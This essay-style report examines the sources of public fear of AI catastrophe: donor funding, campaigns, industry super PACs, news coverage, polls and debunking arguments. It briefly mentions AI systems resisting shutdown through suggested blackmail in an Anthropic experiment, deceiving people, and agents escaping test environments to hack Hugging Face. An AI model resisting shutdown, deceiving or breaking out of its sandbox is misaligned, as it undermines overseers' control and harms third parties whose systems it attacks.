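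Advocates can also use technical research in their campaigns. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and it then drew 10 million views. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's account of how sincere outsiders come to exaggerate predicts this kind of choice.

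### Whether the donors created the belief

The donors say that other people's arguments persuaded them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the theoretical case for catastrophic risk convinced the foundation long ago and that evidence from working systems has since begun to support it. Berger says he was sceptical of the foundation's focus on AI when he joined to work on global health. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and 65 years after Turing's lecture, so it cannot have paid for the original idea.

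Donors who have committed hundreds of millions of dollars would probably call themselves sincere whether or not they were. Older remarks among allies are better evidence of sincerity, and Weiss-Blatt has collected many of them, though for a different purpose. In *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, published in Techdirt, she argues that the movement attracted people with charities for the poor and then steered them towards AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the movement's other causes mattered only because they brought more people to "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

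If Weiss-Blatt is right, the movement misled some of its recruits, but her evidence counts against the idea that its leaders invented the danger. In the strict elite-engineered model, promoters show more fear in public than they feel in private, whereas these leaders showed less than they felt. They were also unlikely to be stirring up a mass panic while advising one another to play the subject down.

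Two donors have since withdrawn, which gives a rough test of how much the concern depended on them. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, and closed when FTX went bankrupt that November. Both open letters appeared the next year, and general concern about AI jumped. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety a last grant of $1.9 million. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* reproduces the foundation's note that this "exit grant" would cover about a year's costs. The centre survived. Fear of extinction fell in 2024 but had recovered by 2026.

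The campaign evidently did not depend on any one of these sponsors, but neither case shows whether it could have continued with no sponsors at all, because other donors were still giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023.

Paid advocates are normal in other causes, some of which have far more money. Philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. Yet the fears people report do not closely match this funding. In YouGov's April 2023 poll on the causes of human extinction, almost as many Americans were concerned about AI as about climate change.

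Money explains how many people hear a warning better than it explains whether they believe it. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make had 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science programme run by the writer Hank Green, which had 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took all points of view seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts are a reason not to assume that the episode persuaded his viewers.

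Grants may shape belief more slowly, by determining who can afford to work on a question. A student who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe can apply for a course, a scholarship and then a research job, all funded by the same few donors. A student who thinks the idea is nonsense will probably do something else. After ten years there will be many more specialists who believe in the danger, even if nobody has changed their mind. Journalists and senators who look for an expert will then tend to find a believer. Coefficient itself says the field relies on too few funders and that new ones could correct its blind spots. This selection effect seems a more serious problem than the possibility that donors pay people to say things they do not believe.

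### Campaigners' trouble with extinction

If the interest-group model is right, the public should come to fear the danger as the campaign describes it. Campaigners complain that this has not happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who want the public to demand action on AI risk, so they have no reason to understate their side's success.

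An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

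Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. Many people may also have heard the argument and found it unconvincing.

The test only ranks messages against one another, so a message about extinction could come last and still move some people. A single badly chosen message can also lower its theme's ranking, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health. Picking a message on a screen is also much easier than writing to a politician. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of the threat as political, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility.

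The team concludes that campaigners should talk about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners take this advice, some future publicity about AI and jobs will come from people whose main fear is extinction. The fear of job losses long predates these campaigns, but the campaigns might make it more salient. Critics who object to recruiting people with malaria nets to interest them in AI could fairly object to this plan too, although its supporters have made it public.

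### Polls that campaigners commission

Campaigners also use polls to show politicians that the public agrees with them. The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 American adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that the technology is safe.

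Before asking about the benefits and risks of "superhuman" AI, the pollsters told respondents that such a system could plan well enough to "outmaneuver human organizations". They also said that many AI researchers think it could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The survey was not one-sided, since it also mentioned enormous benefits and asked people to rate a list of them. But most respondents had probably never considered these claims, so the results show what Americans say after a short briefing, which may differ a good deal from what they thought beforehand.

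Between 61 and 66 per cent of respondents called each of the six listed risks of superhuman AI a good reason not to develop it, whether the risk was human extinction or a transformation of society's values. The answers would probably have varied more if people had weighed each risk separately. They seem to reflect a general unease about AI more than views about particular risks.

Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI's abilities want stronger rules. The pollsters tested knowledge by asking what AI can already do, and they gave credit for saying that it can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Both answers are defensible, but people who already fear AI are more likely to give them, so the knowledge score partly measures the worry it is supposed to explain.

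The wording does not fully explain the results, because pollsters with no stake in the matter find similar attitudes. The level of support for a pause in this survey is close to YouGov's finding in July 2026 that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

### The industry's counter-spending

Companies and investors who reject the warnings, or the rules that might follow from them, have funded their own campaign. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, another Politico report, describes a loosely coordinated effort by IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out", wanted to know a year later exactly what harm a new law would prevent. The network that Bordelon described in October 2023 evidently did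 not control Congress for long.

For the 2026 midterm elections, the industry turned to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes committees with $100 million and advertising campaigns worth millions more. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back the most prominent one, Leading the Future. In March 2026, Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump’s AI Agenda* reported that a second group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend at least $100 million to reward allies of Trump's AI policy and punish its critics. Its backers include Sacks, who had accused the other side of buying public opinion.

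| Spender | Main purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Electing opponents of strict AI rules | About $100 million |
| Innovation Council Action | Supporting Trump's AI policy in the 2026 midterms | At least $100 million planned |
| Future of Life Institute's media programme | Online content about AI risk | About $1.2 million a year planned |
| Coefficient Giving | Research, training and policy work on AI and other catastrophic risks | $409 million in 2025 |

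Which side has more money depends on which spending one counts. Coefficient gave away more in 2025 than the industry's two election funds combined, but mostly for work that few voters will see. Those two funds have far more than the Future of Life Institute's programme for video-makers. A complete comparison would also include political spending by supporters of regulation, which some AI companies have helped fund, and the industry's ordinary advertising.

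The industry's money does not seem to have made AI popular. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) described the AI laboratories as "in full panic" because they thought the public disliked AI and despised data centres. General concern in Pew's surveys was the same in 2026 as in 2023. The campaigners have not clearly shifted public opinion either. Fear of extinction was about as common in the spring of 2026 as just after the pause letter, despite hundreds of millions of dollars in grants, and few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

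Opinion polls are an unfair test of the super PACs, however, because these committees mainly try to influence politicians. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. According to *The Influence Machine*, the ads attacked him over deportations because he had once worked for Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. The article also repeats a second-hand claim that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. Even if that claim is wrong, the strategy makes sense. If other politicians conclude that supporting AI regulation will bring them millions of dollars' worth of attack ads, the committee can get what it wants without changing voters' opinions of AI.

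## Whether warnings change public opinion

Donors can pay for a campaign, and executives can call for a slowdown, without making the public more afraid. In both the elite-engineered and interest-group models, warnings from a few people produce concern among many. For that to happen, journalists have to report a warning, and people have to notice it, believe it and still remember it when they answer a poll.

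Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 45 per cent of the public already fear an AI catastrophe. A new warning reaches 60 per cent of the rest and persuades one in ten of the people it reaches, half of whom are still worried a few months later. The worried share then rises by 55 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 1.7 percentage points, which most polls could not detect. For a rise of ten points, the warning would have to persuade about 30 per cent of the unworried people it reached, and all of them would have to stay worried.

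### Whom journalists quote

Journalists who write about AI rely on business sources more than on government or academic ones. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that a third of British articles from 2018 relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government and nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12 per cent of articles. *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) reviews several such studies and reports that only 4 per cent of articles in a German sample and a British one cited anyone from civil society, such as charities and campaign groups.

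American coverage after ChatGPT's release looks similar. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Employees of commercial technology companies made up 67 per cent of the people quoted, while people from civil society made up 3.5 per cent of those mentioned. Reporters called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

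Executives have far more access to the news than campaigners, but this does not necessarily give them a better chance of starting a panic. These studies count speakers rather than warnings, and an executive who describes a new chatbot is not spreading fear. A reputation for warning also does not seem to bring a company much coverage. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-monitoring firm Carma, found that OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of AI companies, while Anthropic, which is known for its warnings, received 4 per cent.

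Campaigners can also get coverage through executives whom journalists already quote. The heads of three leading companies, for example, signed the extinction statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In a count of sources, a story about that statement may look like industry news, so the low figures for civil society may understate the influence of campaign groups.

### Which dangers reach the news

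Existential risk is a small part of news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 articles that described harms and to sort the harms into categories. About half of these articles (50.6 per cent) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles describing harms, or about one in 36 of all the articles collected. The sorting was rough, since the model put about 15 per cent of a test sample into an irrelevant category, and the collection left out articles behind paywalls.

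The amount of coverage is a poor guide to what people fear. Environmental risks, including AI's use of energy and water, appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of these articles, yet by 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. Coverage may have grown since 2024, but people can also learn about a data centre from an electricity bill or a neighbour.

Warnings increased very quickly in the months before general concern jumped in 2023. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. Warning language became three times as common in sentences about AI, and there were about seven times as many such sentences, so the sample contains roughly twenty times as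 many warnings after the release as before.

Perhaps few of these warnings were about extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 sentences that mentioned danger. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from around a third to around two-thirds. They attribute the increase mainly to mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, and also to references to "AI risks" that named no particular harm. This pattern fits the 2023 opinion polls, in which general concern jumped. It does not show that the coverage caused the jump, because editors also publish more on subjects that readers are already searching for.

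North American coverage of AI is unusually cautionary, but *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that much of the difference from other regions disappears after accounting for the negative tone of North American news in general. Newspapers that cover most subjects negatively will cover AI negatively too, regardless of who funds fellowships, so a gloomy tone is not in itself a sign of a campaign.

### Hearing the argument in person

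On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote it with Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and objections to Soares for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 people answered both surveys.

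*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the next one up. A few people crossing that boundary could cause such a shift. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of participants gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it.

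| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the argument changed their estimates most, as one would expect if it persuades people mainly on first hearing. But before the event, people who already knew the argument well gave estimates no higher than the newcomers did. If hearing it made people permanently more afraid, the better-informed group should have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are already unusually worried.

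The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study also had no control group of similar people who answered twice without attending. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, one therefore cannot tell how much of any change in answers came from the argument and how much from the wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The researchers did not question anyone again weeks later.

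### Experiments and focus groups

Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment, which removes most of these problems. Their headlines about extinction changed opinion a little, at least for a few minutes. But they varied only the subject of the headlines, not the person giving the warning, so their results cannot show whether people listen more to a scientist, a campaigner or a chief executive.

Some weaker evidence comes from the research firm Engagious, which tested scripts on groups of liberal and conservative men and women in the summer of 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a message. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script for the first round, in late July, cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

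For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives with an account of how AI agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This was much more persuasive: participants in the first round had treated catastrophe as conjecture, but many in the second were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident, although it was only weeks old, so even a striking event does not automatically reach the people it would alarm.

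The comparison is informal because Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random and changed other parts of the message at the same time. For example, the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded with references to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That admission alone may have made them more receptive. The firm was also looking for a message that would win support for regulation, and it found that people supported its proposed rules whether or not they feared catastrophe.

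If the result holds up, it matters for both models that rely on warnings. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports a 2019 argument by Neri and Cozman that experts' statements can make the public more aware of existential risks that owe more to expert discussion than to actual incidents. By 2026 there were incidents to point to. A campaigner who publicises one is still a claims-maker, but the incident itself is then part of what persuades the audience.

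### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). On 12 September *The New York Times* reported Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Musk and Altman endorsed.

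Several pollsters asked Americans about AI over the next few weeks. Public First was first, questioning 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* appeared on 18 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for *The Economist* that began the same day. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure, with 73 per cent concerned about human survival.

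| Poll | Date in September 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| YouGov | 18–21 | Seriousness of the risks of AI | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
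| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The questions differ, so these results do not show that concern rose. In the spring, 45 per cent told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The September figure was 28 points higher, but someone may agree that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without expecting it to end the human race.

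YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility of extinction, and a commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* observes that this wording is ambiguous. Some respondents may answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and others according to how terrible it would be.

A closer comparison is with Monmouth's telephone poll of January 2023, in which 55 per cent were worried that machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac also polls by telephone and used similar wording. Wording alone probably does not explain the 18-point difference, but the rise could have happened at any time in the more than three years between the polls.

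Landymore's headline says that most Americans are terrified, but Politico's pollsters asked about the size of a risk, not about people's feelings. The total of 63 per cent includes those who called the risk moderate, and without them it falls to 37 per cent. In *The Argument*'s poll of voters about three months earlier, 27 per cent thought extinction likely. The difference between 27 and 37 per cent may reflect a real increase, or only that people accept "a significant risk" more easily than "likely".

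Quinnipiac University repeated one question word for word. The share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March, then was 53 per cent in September. The two-point drop could easily be chance. General concern therefore rose before the September warnings but not after them.

This does not show that the warnings failed, because they were about extinction, and a person could accept them fully and still expect AI to be useful at work. It does suggest that talk of extinction in September did not raise general concern, whereas it may have done so in 2023. However, YouGov describes concern as rising quickly in its September poll, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain after the same warnings. So the September warnings may have had some effect, but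 it is hard to say how much.

September is a poor natural experiment because other news broke that month. According to The Express Tribune, it emerged on 16 September that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the major hack. If fear did rise in September, the cause may have been the resignation, the executives, the agents' behaviour or all three. To separate these effects, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before and just after each event.

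People could also believe the warnings without trusting the people who gave them. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. Yet only 24 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 49 per cent of Americans must therefore have been concerned about human survival without trusting those leaders.

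When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. The public, then, did not simply accept the account of the danger given by the companies' critics.

### Liberals and conservatives

Since 2023, concern that AI will end the human race has grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. A divide was already visible in early 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to fear that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end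 the human race.

| Poll | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Very concerned about AI | Democrats 49% | Republicans 28% | 21 |
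| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |

The partisan gap is widest on strong concern about AI as a whole and narrower on whether AI could destroy humanity. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain.

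The news each side reads does not explain the split. In the worldwide sample that Allaham and colleagues collected, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets. A second paper by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that when American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, those on the right concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while those on the left wrote more about unreliable systems. If coverage alone produced fear, conservatives should have become more afraid. However, both samples end in October 2024, and only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

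Political leaders may explain more. From January 2025 Trump's administration ridiculed the fear of AI catastrophe, and conservatives may have followed its lead. Liberals may have grown more afraid partly because they distrusted the administration and the executives who dealt with it. On this account, the incidents and warnings pushed everyone towards concern, but the government's dismissals cancelled the effect among its supporters. Opinion polls taken every few months could test this, because if it is right, the two sides should have begun to diverge in 2025. YouGov's comparison of 2023 with 2026 cannot show when the divergence began.

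Engagious's first round suggests a different reason, that conservatives were less willing to believe the executives. The two explanations are compatible, since people often decide whom to believe based on which side the speaker is on. In either case, the same warning affects different audiences differently. An elite that wanted to frighten the whole country would need messengers both sides trusted, and the three rich technology executives do not seem to have had that trust.

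### What a resignation fits

The September warnings are hard to reconcile with the strict elite-engineered model. An employee spoke out first that month, publicly accusing his own company of recklessness, and the chief executive's call followed four days later. Amodei may already have been working on it, since a long essay probably takes more than four days to write. But a company that wanted to control the alarm would be unlikely to begin with such an accusation against itself.

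The interest-group model fits somewhat better. A researcher at an AI company belongs to the middle levels of power, and Coxon was not acting in isolation, since more than 1,100 employees had already signed an open letter in July. But a single employee is not an organised group, and resigning is an odd way to pursue a material interest. A simpler explanation is that he spoke out because of his judgement as a specialist. Campaigners, journalists and rival executives then helped make his warning national news, each for their own reasons.

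The people who began the publicity did not necessarily create the fear. Nearly half of Americans were already concerned about extinction in the spring, so much of the concern that pollsters recorded in September predated Coxon's resignation. The September polls also came too soon to show whether any increase lasted. After the pause letter, concern in YouGov's polling fell by ten points in 20 months, and a fear that depends on headlines should fade in the same way. If concern stays high among both liberals and conservatives after the coverage dies down, the September warnings will be a poor explanation for it.

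## What the origin of a fear shows about whether it is justified

A self-interested person can give a true warning. People who trace the fear of AI catastrophe to company executives or rich donors often conclude that there is little to fear, but they need a separate argument for that conclusion. Still, learning where a belief came from is sometimes a good reason to become less confident in it.

### The genetic fallacy

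Nazi Germany restricted smoking, and when Western countries later considered bans, the tobacco industry reminded people of the precedent. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses this as an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief or practice merely by its origin. The evidence that smoking is harmful would be just as strong if the Nazi party had never existed.

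Evidence about a belief's origin is relevant when it shows how reliable the source is. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. If a friend got a belief from the toy, the friend's opinion is no evidence for it. But the belief may still be true, since the toy is right half the time. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the source is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

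Klement also defends pointing to the origins of a belief in reply to arguments that cite how many people hold it. Campaigners cite opinion polls and surveys of researchers as evidence that AI is dangerous. Their argument assumes that so many people are afraid because of evidence of danger. A critic who replies that publicity or funding better explains the fear commits no fallacy. If the critic is right, the number of frightened people is no longer evidence of danger, though AI may still be dangerous.

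### The debunking argument

Philosophers call the more careful version of this criticism a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines someone who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. The reader should stop believing the book. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, call cases like this "genealogical defeat", where learning the origin of a belief makes it irrational to keep it.

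Applied to the fear of AI catastrophe, with X standing for whoever promoted it, the argument has three premises:

1. X's promotion caused people to have the fear.
2. X would have promoted it whether or not the danger was real.
3. These people have no independent evidence of the danger.

If all three are true, these people's fear is unsupported.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to the theory of relativity. Similarly, a student may fear AI only because a donor paid for her to take a course. If good arguments she read there persuaded her, the donor's funding explains how she came across them but does not undermine them. The critic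 has to show that the promotion itself, rather than the arguments, persuaded her.

Kahane also stresses that a debunking argument cannot show that a belief is false. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose someone who has heard no warnings puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. Hearing a warning multiplies those odds by the chance of hearing it if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if it is not. The table uses invented figures.

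| Source of the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Chance of catastrophe after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful specialist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| A sincere but stubborn campaigner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% |
| A promoter who would warn either way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| A company that hides real dangers and advertises invented ones | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5% |

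Someone who mistook the promoter for a careful specialist and then learned the truth should lower their estimate from 31 per cent back to 10 per cent, not to zero. Only the warning from the company in the last row is evidence against the danger.

### Applying the argument to each model

The second premise is strongest in the strict elite-engineered model. If executives promote a danger they believe is invented, their warnings are no evidence for it. Their private disbelief might even be evidence against it, since they know their own technology better than most outsiders. But a critic cannot assume that they know the danger is exaggerated, because whether it is exaggerated is what is in dispute.

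For AI, the weakest premise in the elite-engineered model is that the elite caused the fear. Monmouth found that many Americans already feared AI in 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Few Americans now trust the leaders of AI companies, so those leaders are unlikely to be the only reason people are afraid.

In the interest-group model, the second premise is usually the weakest. Sincere campaigners have generally been convinced by something, and better evidence might change their minds. Yudkowsky, for example, put his funding at some risk when he changed his mind about building a superintelligence. But he became more alarmed, and an organisation with staff and donors would find it harder to announce that its problem had gone away. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the idea that AI safety research is a scheme to collect money. They argue that if safety proved easy and all the researchers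 lost their jobs, humanity would still be better off for having looked into it. That is true, but critics ask whether the researchers would notice that safety was easy, and say so.

Sincere people can also be a biased sample. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a lawyer will look for experts who support her side, so a juror may discount what they say without thinking that any of them is biased. Grants for AI safety can select for worried specialists in the same way. A senator learns less from five grant-funded specialists than from five picked at random, because the donors could probably have found five worried ones even if the danger were not real. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of danger, though each specialist's reasons may still be good.

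The grassroots model has no promoter, so X has to be the public's own experience or anxiety. People who object to a data centre because their electricity bills have gone up have independent evidence, so the third premise fails. But nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and experience of today's chatbots may be a poor guide to future systems. People may be too impressed by a chatbot's fluency or too reassured by its silly mistakes.

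If the fear comes from films or displaced anxiety, the second premise is plausible, because film-makers would make films about rebellious robots whether or not real ones were dangerous. But the critic then has to show that one of these caused the fear. The polls offer little support for displacement, and nobody has measured the effect of the films.

### The public's reasons and the specialists' reasons

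People may hold the same belief for good or poor reasons. Kahane distinguishes whether a person's belief is justified from whether it could be. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* has a poor reason. A researcher may share the fear because of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and pointing to the film doesn't answer that argument.

Most people cannot check technical arguments about AI, so they must rely on those who can. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky compares this to trusting the chess computer Deep Blue. We cannot examine all the positions it considers, but we trust its moves because we understand how it chooses them. A member of the public who trusts Hinton may therefore have a good reason to fear AI, if Hinton is a reliable judge of AI's dangers and not just of how to build neural networks.

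Specialists can be wrong too, and their opinions have causes. Many answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey were probably guesses, and trusting a guess is little better than guessing oneself. The opinions of researchers who have studied the arguments deserve more weight, though some of these researchers may have been worried before they studied them.

### The ozone warning

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. At a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, they said that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization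 of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). They called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays.

This looks much like the start of a panic in the interest-group model. Specialists and campaigners publicised an invisible danger and a frightening figure before anyone had detected a loss of ozone. One trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, ran a full-page advertisement that read, "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed" (quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*).

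For a while the evidence seemed to support DuPont. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that in 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 per cent, down from earlier estimates of 10 to 15 per cent. Anyone who had dismissed the alarm as something campaigners invented would have felt vindicated.

Then in 1985 British scientists reported that large amounts of ozone had been disappearing over Antarctica every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted such a fast loss. The scientists blamed CFCs before they had proof, as Andersen and colleagues acknowledge, but further research supported their explanation. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit CFCs, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms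 long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer is now recovering.

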